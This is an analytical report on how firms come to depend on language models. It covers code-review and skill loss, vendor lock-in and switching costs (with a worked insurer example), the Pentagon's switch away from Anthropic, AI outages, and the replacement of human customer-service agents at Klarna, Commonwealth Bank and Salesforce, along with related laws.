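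Most firms still seem to be reading the code that models write, though reviews are taking longer. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) cites data on more than 10,000 developers in which completed code changes rose by 98% and review time by 91%. Review time should have fallen if teams had stopped checking the code, but it also grows when changes sit in a queue, so the increase doesn't prove that anyone read them carefully. Pressure to clear the queue could lead reviewers to start approving code they haven't understood.

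The ability to check work may not decline at the same rate as the ability to produce it, but few researchers have tested this. The debugging questions in the Trio quiz come close to testing it, but participants answered them within minutes of the task. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) concludes that the existing experiments don't establish lasting skill loss, and that none of them tests whether people can still check claims by themselves after a delay.

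Firms faced a similar problem when they outsourced work to other companies. A buyer has to specify what it wants, check what it gets and deal with whatever goes wrong. Economists count this work as a transaction cost and have long used the concept to analyse IT outsourcing. Farrag applies the same theory to AI-written code, arguing that transaction costs are high because the code is specific to the firm and the model's output is unpredictable. A firm that has dismissed its programmers will struggle to write the specification or notice that the product doesn't meet it, whether the supplier is a contractor or a model.

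Boeing, for example, left much of the detailed design of its 787 airliner to suppliers, as well as the manufacturing. It later bought a supplier's factory in South Carolina to get the work under control, and the aircraft still entered service more than three years late. In 2011 Jim Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner business, said that the recovery had cost far more than keeping the key technologies close to home would have. Outsourcing wasn't the only cause of the delay, since the 787 was also the first large airliner with a mostly composite structure. The case also doesn't show how often companies regret outsourcing, because successful outsourcing rarely becomes well known.

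The comparison with language models is imperfect, because delegating to a model can make lost knowledge either harder or easier to recover. Somebody at a contractor understands the system it built, and the buyer may be able to hire that person, whereas perhaps nobody understands a system built by a model. But a model can also explain unfamiliar code in minutes, at almost no cost, to anyone competent enough to follow. That makes lost knowledge much cheaper to recover, as long as the firm still employs such a person.

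So far, the evidence that language models have caused organisations to lose expertise is anecdotal. Firms could test for this loss by picking a few parts of their software at random every year and asking the staff responsible to explain them and repair a fault planted in them, without using AI. Law firms could do the same with contract clauses. A decline in results over several years would be much stronger evidence than interviews, and firms would learn which gaps to fill before an emergency exposed them.

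### Do weaker skills lead to more delegation?

Learners who get finished answers from the model end up less able to do without it than people who practised, which meets the first condition of the three-part test. The colonoscopy studies do not settle whether experts meet it too.

On the second condition, some evidence suggests that people with weaker skills use AI more. Shen and Tamkin cite a study of a programming course in which less proficient students were more likely to ask AI for help. But those students may have been weak before they started using AI.

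One experiment has come close to testing whether people who lose skill by using AI then use it more. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with optional AI help, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it cost less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. Because the final phase didn't allow AI, the experiment couldn't show whether those participants would have asked for more help. A fourth phase with the help available again would test this, at least for logic puzzles.

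Liu and colleagues propose a feedback loop that could affect even people who keep their skills. Each instant answer changes people's sense of how long a task should take, so unaided work feels slower and they turn to AI again. The developers METR studied sound as though this has happened to them. But people who use AI because it is faster aren't dependent on it as long as they can still do the work themselves, even if working unaided now feels intolerable.

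As for the third condition, an expert may find it very easy to go back to unaided work. The Norwegian doctors did so without special retraining or any clear loss. Someone who never learned the skill has to learn it later, probably on a higher salary and with clients waiting. Whether that is worse than learning at the start depends on how much time the model saved in the meantime, which was about two minutes in the Trio experiment. For whole organisations, Albaugh's remark is the clearest statement that leaving cost more than staying would have, but it was about aeroplanes rather than language models.

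## Workflow redesign, vendor lock-in and switching costs

Vendor lock-in is dependence on one supplier, which is a separate problem from dependence on language models in general. An insurer that has let its claims handlers go may have only the second problem. It can move to a competitor if its vendor doubles the price, but it would need its handlers back if every vendor did the same, or if a court ruled that a person must decide each claim. Dependence on language models can grow while dependence on any one supplier shrinks, because a firm that can change vendors in a month has less reason to hesitate before giving a model more work.

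### What a firm builds around a model

Suppose an insurer receives 500 small property claims a day and wants a model to settle them. Its staff first write prompts that tell the model what each policy covers and when to refuse a claim. They adjust the wording for months, until the model stops mistaking burst pipes for floods. They also assemble a test set of 1,000 old claims with known correct decisions, and run the model on it whenever they change anything.

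Next, they connect the model to the firm's policy documents and payment records. They may also fine-tune it (train it further on the firm's past decisions). At first it can only draft letters, but later they let it pay claims of up to $2,000 by itself. Most claims handlers leave, and those who stay become reviewers. Finally, the sales department starts promising customers a decision within an hour.

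Some of this work would survive a change of model, and less of it would survive a return to people:

| Part of the system | Moving to another model | Going back to people |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Text transfers, but needs retesting | Useful as a rough manual |
| Test set | Transfers fully | Useful for training new staff |
| Connected data | Documents transfer; the search index doesn't | People need readable files and screens |
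| Fine-tuning | Past decisions transfer; the tuned model doesn't | Past decisions serve as examples |
| Permissions | Rules transfer after a security review | People need accounts and spending limits |
| Staff roles | Reviewers stay, but have new errors to learn | The firm needs handlers again |
| One-hour deadline | Transfers | Requires far more staff or a longer deadline |

The search index makes switching models harder because it often consists of embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each passage. Different models produce different numbers, so a firm that switches has to process all its documents again. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) gives embeddings as an example of how closely a system can be tied to one model. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) adds the example of products designed around a particular model's features or fine-tuning. It also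 describes gateways, programs between a firm's software and the models that let staff redirect requests without rewriting all of that software.

Reviewers' habits are harder to change. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that people learn by trial and error which of a model's outputs need a second look. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies how people over-rely on machines, worries that after a switch, reviewers will keep checking for the old model's mistakes while the new model makes different ones.

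The one-hour deadline may be the most expensive part to undo. A handler who settles 20 claims in an eight-hour day spends 24 minutes on each, so 25 handlers can settle 500 a day. With a week to answer, they can clear Monday's backlog on Thursday. But if 150 claims arrive in the busiest hour and customers expect an answer within an hour, the insurer needs about 60 handlers, many of whom will have little to do for the rest of the day. Going back to a one-week deadline might lose it customers to insurers that still answer within an hour.

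### When switching pays

A switching cost is what a firm must spend or lose to change supplier or to go back to its former way of working. In the standard economic account, a firm switches when its future savings are worth more than this cost:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{g}{(1+r)^t} > K$$

$g$ is the saving each year, $K$ is the switching cost, and $T$ is the number of years the firm looks ahead. The discount rate, $r$, makes later savings count for less. If the insurer looks three years ahead and discounts at 10%, saving $1 every year is worth about $2.49 today. It should therefore switch if the yearly saving is more than about 40% of the switching cost.

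The insurer's costs might look like this:

| | To a rival model | To human handlers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and tests | $80,000 | – |
| Connections, forms and queues | $40,000 | $100,000 |
| Running old and new side by side | $30,000 | $200,000 |
| Recruitment | – | $400,000 |
| Training and slow first months | – | $700,000 |
| **Total** | **$150,000** | **$1,400,000** |
| Yearly saving needed | $60,000 | $563,000 |

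Suppose the model and its reviewers cost $1 million a year, while 25 handlers working to the old deadline would cost $1.8 million. The insurer would then gain by switching to a rival model that saves $100,000 a year. If only the current vendor raised its price, the insurer would switch to a rival.

If all vendors raise their prices so that any model costs $2.2 million a year, handlers would be $400,000 a year cheaper. That saving doesn't justify spending $1.4 million to get them back, so the insurer keeps using a model at a price that would have stopped it from adopting one in the first place. It returns to handlers only when a model costs more than about $2.36 million a year. This is hysteresis, as in the skill models of Frigerio and colleagues and of Lambiotte, but here it would occur even if the former handlers had lost none of their skill, because the insurer would still have to find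 and rehire them.

### Most firms have added a tool without redesigning the work

This example applies only to firms that have rebuilt their work around a model. A firm that just gave its handlers a chatbot can withdraw it. In the survey covered by Risk Management Magazine's *Sanctioned AI Use Rose 50% in 2025* (2026), 30% of organisations were redesigning key processes around AI, 37% were using it with little or no change to their processes, and 84% had not redesigned jobs.

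Later in 2026, the consultancy Deloitte reported that 60% of the leaders it surveyed had redesigned jobs around AI to at least a moderate degree. It's hard to believe that so much changed within months. "Moderate" redesign may include small changes, and executives like to appear to be keeping up. According to Gallup, only about one in ten employees at organisations that have adopted AI strongly agree that it has transformed how work gets done there. Along with the Census finding that two thirds of AI-using firms use it only to help with tasks, this suggests that only a minority of firms would so far find it expensive to return to their earlier ways of working.

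### Firms add suppliers more often than they replace them

Businesses have quickly shifted their spending between vendors. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that OpenAI's share of large firms' spending on language models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40% and Google's from 7% to 21%. These figures come from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, so they may be biased in Anthropic's favor.

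However, only 11% of teams had changed provider in the previous year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from a vendor they already used. These figures are compatible because firms can add suppliers without dropping any. Suppose a bank spends $1 million with OpenAI in 2023. Two years later, it spends $1.2 million with OpenAI and $1.8 million with Anthropic. OpenAI's share has fallen from 100% to 40%, yet the bank pays it more and spends three times as much on language models overall. Measured by supplier share, the bank depends less on OpenAI, but its dependence on language models may well have grown.

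Many individuals also use more than one assistant. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of 237 people who use AI assistants, 82.4% had used at least two in the previous six months and 52.9% at least three. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) found that software applications commonly use several models at once. The data came from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives customers access to many models through one connection, so its customers are probably unusually willing to switch.

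*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites research on OpenRouter's traffic from May to September 2025. Closed models, which only their makers can run or license, handled about 80% of the text. They cost $1.86 per million tokens (the fragments of text by which vendors charge), compared with $0.23 for open models, which performed about 90% as well. The paper takes this as evidence of switching costs, but switching is unusually easy on OpenRouter, so they should matter less there than almost anywhere else. It seems more likely that customers thought the extra performance was worth paying for, or trusted the better-known vendors more.

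### What happened when models disappeared

The clearest test of switching came on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said it would disable both models for every customer but keep its other models available. Mitchell's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (2026) reports that the company could not check users' nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls after 19 days.

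*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) counted the pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) of 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 during the three days before the suspension. The programmers stopped using it within a day of the order. Of their pull requests that named a Claude model, 82% named Fable 5 in those three days, and about three quarters named Opus 4.8 during the suspension. Opus 4.8 is an older Anthropic model that scored 11 points lower on a standard coding test.

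The contributors didn't slow down while Fable 5 was suspended. Counting all their work, they opened an average of 4.8 pull requests a day before Fable 5 came out and 5.0 during the suspension. The share that the project accepted within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, and the true difference could have been zero. After Fable 5 came back, only 27% of their pull requests named it.

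This was a very easy switch, because the programmers kept the same vendor and coding tool and had had only three days to get used to the new model. The figures are weak evidence about quality, since in a sample of these pull requests the programmers themselves made 95% of the merges, usually without anyone else's approval. The low rate of return is also less striking than it looks, because Hua selected people who had used Fable 5 in its first three days. Many were presumably just trying it out, so their use would probably have fallen without any suspension.

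Some users are attached to a particular model. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, then restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days because so many people complained. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), which examines the resulting Keep4o movement, argues that habits formed with one model may not carry over to another that can do the same things. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, and its users had to adapt to another model or leave ChatGPT.

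Vendors usually give businesses some warning before retiring a model. Retirements are a nuisance, but they may make firms less dependent on their vendors. An insurer that has to move to a newer model every year or so will keep its test set up to date, and it can use the same test set to try a competitor's model.

### The Pentagon's move away from Anthropic

Leaving a vendor altogether takes longer. By early 2026, Claude was embedded in the US military's classified networks, the first language model approved for them. Anthropic refused to let the military use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. PBS reported that on 27 February President Trump ordered most federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon six months to do so. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026),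 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff on 6 March to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 2 September.

Finding and installing a replacement model was easier than moving operations to it. OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, and a source close to Palantir, the contractor that hosted Claude there, told Scientific American that installing a different model was simple. But Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) quoted the Pentagon's AI chief as saying it would take more than a month just to begin moving operations in Iran to another model.

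Air Force Times (2026) reported that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven, its system for intelligence analysis and targeting, which contained prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool. Developers stood to lose agents they had made for searching large amounts of data. One contractor's chief executive said that recertifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff were "slow-rolling" the move away from Claude because they preferred it or expected the two sides to settle. An official said that people were now doing some of Claude's former tasks, such as querying large datasets, by hand in Excel.

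The Pentagon's switch away from Anthropic went faster than the contractor had feared. On 10 September, eight days after the deadline, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the Maven work had moved months earlier. He also said that users liked the newer ChatGPT models better (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October, Palantir's technology chief said that Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

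Both men had reasons to call the move a success. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic, and Palantir sells Maven to the military. Nobody has published figures on how much work the Pentagon lost or what the move cost. Still, six or seven months is a short time to replace a supplier on classified networks, where, according to Kahn, even installing Microsoft Office takes months.

Civilian agencies more successfully resisted the president's instruction to stop using Claude. The Federal Communications Commission placed orders for Claude in May and July, months after the instruction, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). In August, a district judge struck down one of the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. An appeals court upheld the other in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals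 court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The dispute reduced the military's dependence on Anthropic without reducing its use of language models. Michael called it a mistake to have relied on a single model, and the Pentagon now uses several. One official told Vincent that staff now had to run any piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. Another complained that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with Claude, mainly because the government's platform didn't let people build agents or connect AI to their email. This official missed having those features at least as much as the model itself.

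### Working without any model

The Pentagon and the Fable 5 users could turn to other models. An outage that affects several vendors at once comes closer to showing how people manage without any model. In November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT and much else. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok went down on the same morning. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) called this unusual. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reported that the vendors had identified no common cause, so it may have been a coincidence.

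If two vendors are each down 0.5% of the time, a firm that uses only one of them loses about 44 hours of service a year. A firm that can switch between them loses only about 13 minutes, as long as the failures are independent. If the vendors share a weak point, such as a network provider, the second contract provides much less protection.

Brief outages don't reveal much about dependence, because most people can wait until the service returns. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten heavy users in South Korea to work for four days without any language model and keep a diary. They managed, but one worked overtime because finding materials took so much longer. Others put tasks off until the study ended or accepted lower standards, such as sending a professor an email in imperfect English. A junior developer described himself as someone "who can't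 even catch a bug".

Some participants' reactions suggest that it is easier to replace one model with another than with a person. One said she would normally rather switch from ChatGPT to Grok than ask a colleague for another view. Another avoided asking people because he didn't want to seem too lazy to look things up. When they had no choice but to ask people, some found them more helpful than the model.

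Six of the ten were students, the researchers had chosen people who scored high on a dependence questionnaire, and nobody measured their output. Four days is also too short to show whether they would have adjusted. But one student said she wouldn't have taken part if she'd had a coding assignment due that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. So studies like this will tend to miss the most dependent people, or include them in weeks when going without ChatGPT doesn't matter.

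Hua notes that studies of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 compared having AI with not having it, which is the comparison needed here. But the ban came within months of ChatGPT's release, before firms had time to reorganize much work around it.

### What makes it easier to leave

Open-weight models give firms the most protection from a supplier, because a firm can download one and run it on its own computers, and the maker can't then withdraw it or raise its price. Gateways make it easier to move between vendors, and competition has made a given level of ability much cheaper. But lower prices also encourage firms to use models more. According to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise*, average spending on language models per large firm rose from about $4.5 million to $7 million in two years.

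European law also makes it easier to change suppliers. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given customers of cloud services the right to switch provider with no more than two months' notice, and normally to complete the move within another 30 days. From 12 January 2027, providers may no longer charge for switching. The Act probably covers most hosted language models. It would help the insurer get its documents and records out, but it won't make a rival model respond to the old prompts the same way.

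Financial firms in the EU have stricter duties under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. A bank or insurer that uses an outside technology service to support a critical function must have a tested plan for leaving the provider without disrupting its business, and must consider whether it relies too heavily on one provider. European supervisors directly oversee the technology companies they consider critical to the financial system. Their first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

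An exit plan under DORA can involve moving the work to another provider or bringing it in-house. Bringing it in-house could mean running an open-weight model on the firm's own machines, so a bank could have an excellent plan and still employ nobody who can do the work without a model. Regulators could check for this by asking firms to run a critical process for a day without any language model and report how much they got done. An insurer would learn whether its reviewers can still settle claims and how long its customers would have to wait.

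### Does redesign feed on itself?

On the first part of the three-part test, redesign reduces a firm's ability to work without a model if the firm also gives up the staff, forms and slower deadlines that people need to do the work themselves. A minority of firms seem to have gone far enough for this to matter. Even the Pentagon, which used Claude heavily, could still do some of that work in Excel. Dependence on a single supplier is easier to avoid, because each vendor a firm adds gives it another one to switch to.

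The second part requires this lost ability to lead to more delegation. That could plausibly happen when speeding up one step overloads the next. In the software data that Farrag cites, completed code changes and review time both roughly doubled. A firm with a growing queue of code to review and few people left who can review it may give that work to a model too. No study has shown how often this happens. The official who required staff to use AI wanted them to learn it, a reason to delegate more that is unrelated to lost ability.

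Whether the insurer loses money by adopting the model and then going back to people depends partly on when it goes back. Using the model saves $800,000 a year, and going back would cost $1.4 million, so the insurer would lose money if it went back after one year but still come out ahead after two. This calculation is based on the insurer recruiting at its own pace while other insurers carry on as before. If a court banned automated claims decisions with a month's notice, all of them would be trying to hire the same few handlers at once, and going back would cost much more.

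## Removal of human contact in customer service

Customer service gave firms an early chance to delegate a whole job to language models. Customers ask the same questions thousands of times, and most of the answers are already written down. Contractors often do the work, so a firm can shrink its service team without dismissing employees. The people who lose access to a human are mostly customers, who usually can't overrule the model as a manager could.

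### How an AI-first channel works

A firm usually starts by giving the model its help pages and the procedures its staff already follow. Klarna, the Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, gave its assistant clear instructions and good documentation, as it would a new employee, according to Sequoia Capital's *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*. The model reads each message, then answers it, deflects the customer to a help page or form, or escalates the case to a person. In an Associated Press article on rehiring after AI job cuts (Bussewitz, 2026), management professor Brooks Holtom says that service bots often have to escalate because someone must judge how serious a complaint is and find a creative solution within the rules.

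The firm then makes the model the first stop for everyone. It moves the phone number off the contact page or puts it behind the chat, and it stops replacing agents who leave. Many firms judge the result by the containment rate, the share of contacts that never reach a person:

$$\text{containment} = \frac{\text{solved by the model} + \text{abandoned}}{\text{all contacts}}$$

Containment, the share of contacts that never reach an agent, includes customers who give up as well as those whose problems the model solves. Suppose an online shoe shop gets 10,000 contacts a month. The model solves 5,000 of them, 2,000 customers give up, and 3,000 reach an agent, so containment is 70%. The shop then makes the "talk to a person" button harder to find, and another 1,000 customers give up. Containment rises to 80% and the shop needs a third fewer agents, although the model still solves only 5,000 contacts.

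Other common measures can also miss customers who give up. Those who close the chat in disgust are probably less likely to fill in the satisfaction survey, and they don't count as repeat inquiries if they never come back. Mitchell (2026), in *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps*, complains that service teams often treat containment and deflection as the strategy itself. A better check would be to contact a random sample of customers a week later, including those who gave up, and ask whether the problem had gone away.

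The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in 1970 that unhappy customers can leave or complain, which he called exit and voice. Removing people from a service channel mainly weakens voice, because an agent who takes forty calls about the same wrong charge can tell a manager that the billing system is broken and refund the fortieth caller immediately. Shoppers can still switch stores, but that option isn't available to someone disputing a debt.

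A better model can help with part of this. *Klarna CEO* (Kantrowitz, 2025) reports that Klarna's assistant at first couldn't tell people why Klarna had refused them a service, but by May 2025 it could. A customer who thinks the refusal is a mistake still needs someone with the power to change it.

### Klarna's assistant and its human agents

Klarna (2024) announced in February that its assistant, built on OpenAI's technology, had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of the company's service chats. Klarna equated this with the work of 700 full-time agents. It said that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, that repeat inquiries had dropped by 25%, and that customers got an answer in under two minutes instead of 11. It expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year. OpenAI repeats these claims in its marketing, so the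 two accounts amount to one source.

In an early test described in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Klarna's AI chatbot*, the assistant answered from existing documentation and quickly handed the customer to a person when that didn't work. It acted more as a filter for human agents than as a replacement for them.

Klarna's later figures suggest that "the work of 700 agents" is a loose measure. In the first month, the assistant handled about 3,300 conversations for each agent it supposedly replaced. In May 2025, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski told Kantrowitz that it handled 1.3 million "errands" a month, the work of about 800 people. That is about 1,600 errands per person. One errand may take several conversations, and the assistant may have moved on to harder ones. But the rise from 700 to 800 doesn't mean that it was serving more customers, and its share of chats was still two thirds.

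That same month, Klarna was using a "few thousand" outsourced human agents, according to Siemiatkowski. If that meant 3,000, the assistant was handling two thirds of the chats but doing only about a fifth of the work. The remaining chats were presumably longer, and the human agents also handled other channels.

The supposed reversal also came in May 2025. In a Bloomberg interview carried by The Star as *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), Siemiatkowski said that Klarna had put too much weight on cost and ended up with "lower quality". After more than a year without hiring, Klarna would recruit remote agents who could log in for work as Uber drivers do, so that customers could always reach a person. Two had started, and Siemiatkowski hoped that the scheme would eventually replace the outsourced workforce.

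About a week later, Siemiatkowski told Kantrowitz that headlines about a retreat from AI were wrong. He said the assistant was taking on more difficult cases and "eating up into level-two support". The two interviews can be reconciled, because Klarna wanted better human agents for difficult conversations, working for Klarna instead of a contractor, while AI took over more of the other work. In June, Siemiatkowski said the change would reduce Klarna's dependence on outsourcing, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Promises Customers ‘Human Connection’ Amid AI Adoption*.

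The assistant's reported workload kept growing. According to CXM (2025), Siemiatkowski said on a November 2025 earnings call that it was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved about $60 million. If that figure covers the whole period since launch, Klarna saved money somewhat more slowly than its first forecast implied. Finextra also reports a 40% fall in service costs per transaction, but Klarna measured that from early 2023, a year before the assistant went live.

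By February 2026, Siemiatkowski was describing two levels of service, with cheap AI support for everyone and human contact as a "VIP experience". According to Customer Experience Dive, he compared this with furniture, where factories made the basic product cheap and people came to value the handmade kind. Klarna was recruiting its most enthusiastic customers as part-time agents, and he said that satisfaction with them was "through the roof". That satisfaction may partly reflect which customers reach these agents, since people who wanted a human and got one have a reason to be pleased.

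Siemiatkowski also said that nobody lost a job when the assistant launched, because the contractors moved their staff to other clients. His company was only a client of those contractors, so it was poorly placed to know this. The contractors' investors were more worried, and shares in Teleperformance, a large call-centre company, fell sharply after the 2024 announcement.

Klarna has not reversed its wider job cuts, but AI explains less of them than the company suggests. Its workforce fell from about 7,000 in 2022 to about 3,000, a drop that Customer Experience Dive attributes to AI. Kantrowitz puts the workforce at 5,527 in December 2022, one month after ChatGPT came out. On those numbers, more than a third of the drop happened before language models could have contributed much to it.

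Klarna's workforce has also not shrunk as fast as the company predicted. In May 2025, Siemiatkowski expected it to fall from 3,000 to about 2,500 within a year, but Mitchell still put it above 3,000 nine months later. The newer forecast is fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030. Fortune (2026) reports that about 20% of employees leave each year, which would bring the total below 2,000 within two years if Klarna replaced none of them. Klarna could therefore hire a good number of people and still meet this forecast.

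In October 2026, Bussewitz was still citing Klarna as an example of the "AI boomerang", in which companies bring people back after AI-related cuts. The following month, Klarna opened a waiting list for a personal assistant on WhatsApp and iMessage that handles shopping, returns and bookings (*From returns to restaurant bookings*, 2026). Klarna is better described as a company that delegated most simple service work, kept delegating, and added a human option whose size remains unclear.

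### The Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 90 jobs, including 45 it planned to replace with an AI voice bot on its customer inquiry line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank claimed that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, but staff reported rising workloads, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*.

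Even if the bank's figure of 2,000 calls a week was right, it only weakly supported 45 redundancies. At ten minutes each, those calls would take about 333 hours, roughly the weekly work of nine full-time agents. Justifying all 45 redundancies would have required much longer calls or further reductions in call volume that hadn't happened yet.

The staff knew that the phones were getting busier. In *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, the Finance Sector Union says that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer calls. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. The union has an interest in this version of events, but *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025) reports that the bank accepted that workloads had increased, apologised and let the affected staff choose between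 staying and voluntary redundancy.

Information Age's *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI* (2026) lists this as a case of rehiring, but it was closer to a cancelled cut, since the bank reversed the decision within weeks and the affected staff could keep their jobs. That made the reversal unusually cheap. Unlike customers, the agents saw the rising call volume themselves and could object through a union and a tribunal.

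Commonwealth Bank continued to cut jobs, making more technology staff redundant in September 2026, according to Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026). The union called the cuts "savage". In November, the heads of Australia's four largest banks faced a two-day parliamentary inquiry into thousands of job cuts linked to AI and offshoring, according to The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026). When a bank moves a customer service job offshore, customers can still speak to a person, so job cuts of this kind don't necessarily remove human contact.

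### Salesforce's larger reduction

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, cut far more. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast in 2025 that AI agents had let the company reduce its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Salesforce said it had moved hundreds of people to other departments and no longer needed to replace support engineers who left. Those moves account for only a small part of the reduction of about 4,000, so most of it must have come from people leaving the company, whether or not by choice.

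Salesforce is the best-known large company to have kept its cuts, having announced no reversal like the Commonwealth Bank's. This doesn't prove that the cuts worked, because Salesforce sells the AI agents it credits with the savings, and a public reversal would hurt it more than it would hurt a bank. Bussewitz quotes Lucy Beaumont, of the employment-testing company SHL, on firms that rehire quietly to avoid admitting a mistake to shareholders.

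### What customers and service managers report

Most of the survey evidence comes from companies that sell to customer service departments. Gartner sells research and advice, Qualtrics sells software for surveying customers, and each paid for its own surveys.

| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner, December 2023 | 5,728 customers | 64% would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service |
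| The same survey | | 14% of issues were fully resolved through self-service |
| Qualtrics, 2025 | More than 20,000 consumers in 14 countries | Nearly one in five who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit |
| Gartner, March 2025 | 163 service leaders | 95% planned to keep human agents |
| Gartner, October 2025 | 321 service leaders | 20% had cut staff because of AI |

In Gartner's 2023 survey, customers' main worry about AI was that it would become harder to reach a person. The survey's 14% resolution rate for self-service is weak evidence about current assistants, because most firms had not yet deployed language models and self-service includes ordinary web pages. It does show that the share of customers who never reach an agent can be much larger than the share whose problems are resolved.

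The 95% in the March 2025 poll can include firms that made deep cuts, since a firm that goes from 1,000 agents to 50 has still kept human agents. The October survey is more useful because it covered cuts that had already happened. Four fifths of service leaders reported none due to AI, so Klarna and Salesforce are not typical of service departments.

Gartner's best-known forecast is that, by 2027, half of the organisations that expected to cut their service workforce significantly will abandon those plans. News stories sometimes misreport this as a survey finding. Because the forecast is about plans, it could come true without any dismissed agents being rehired.

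There is little independent evidence on complaints. In 2023, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau described bank customers caught in "doom loops" with chatbots that kept returning unhelpful answers and offered no way to reach a person. Most of those chatbots were much simpler than current models, which understand far more of what customers ask. But a better model doesn't give customers a way to reach a person if the firm has decided not to offer one.

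### Laws that restore access to a person

Spain has the strongest general law. Its customer service act, Law 10/2025, took effect in December 2025 and gives companies until 28 December 2026 to adapt. Large companies and providers of basic services, such as energy and telecoms, can't rely on automated systems alone, and customers who phone can ask for a person. Companies must answer 95% of those requests within three minutes on average. This sets a minimum standard for the human service, which Klarna's promise of a human option doesn't do. It is too early to know how companies will comply, or how many of the people answering will have the authority to resolve customers' problems.

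EU rules are narrower but more relevant to Klarna. Since June 2026, EU law has entitled people buying financial services remotely to human intervention when the seller uses online tools such as chatbots, at least before they sign. A revised consumer credit directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, covers many buy-now-pay-later loans. It lets applicants ask a person to explain and review a creditworthiness assessment that used automated processing. Unlike an assistant that can only explain a refusal, the reviewer can change the outcome.

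The European Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, and its 2025 consultation covered access to a person when a trader uses a chatbot. The Commission scheduled the proposal for the end of 2026. Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on it, so any general EU right to reach a person is probably years away.

In the US, the consumer bureau announced plans in 2024 to tackle doom loops but issued no rule before the administration changed. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, a bipartisan Senate bill introduced in July 2025, would require firms to disclose the use of AI in customer service and transfer callers to a person in the US on request. It would also deny some federal support to firms that move call centres abroad. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027. State laws have mostly dealt with disclosure, which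 doesn't guarantee that customers can reach a person. Maine, for instance, requires firms to tell customers they are dealing with a chatbot if they might otherwise mistake it for a person.

### Does the loss of human contact feed on itself?

Replacing human agents with a model lowers a firm's capacity to serve customers without it. Salesforce, with 5,000 support staff, could not quickly do the work of 9,000 if it stopped using the model. The effect on Klarna is less clear because contractors employed its agents, so the capacity moved elsewhere in the industry and Klarna could try to buy it back. That would not work if most of the contractors' clients cut their orders and the contractors shrank.

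Cutting agents could plausibly lead to more delegation. With fewer agents, phone queues get longer, so more customers try the bot. The firm sees bot use rise and a larger share of contacts end without an agent, takes this as a sign that customers prefer the bot, and cuts more agents. The evidence on Klarna and Salesforce does not establish that this has happened at either firm. At the Commonwealth Bank, pressure on the phones led to overtime and then to a reversal. But the bank's own agents could dispute its figures, whereas a firm that has outsourced its agents may never hear from them.

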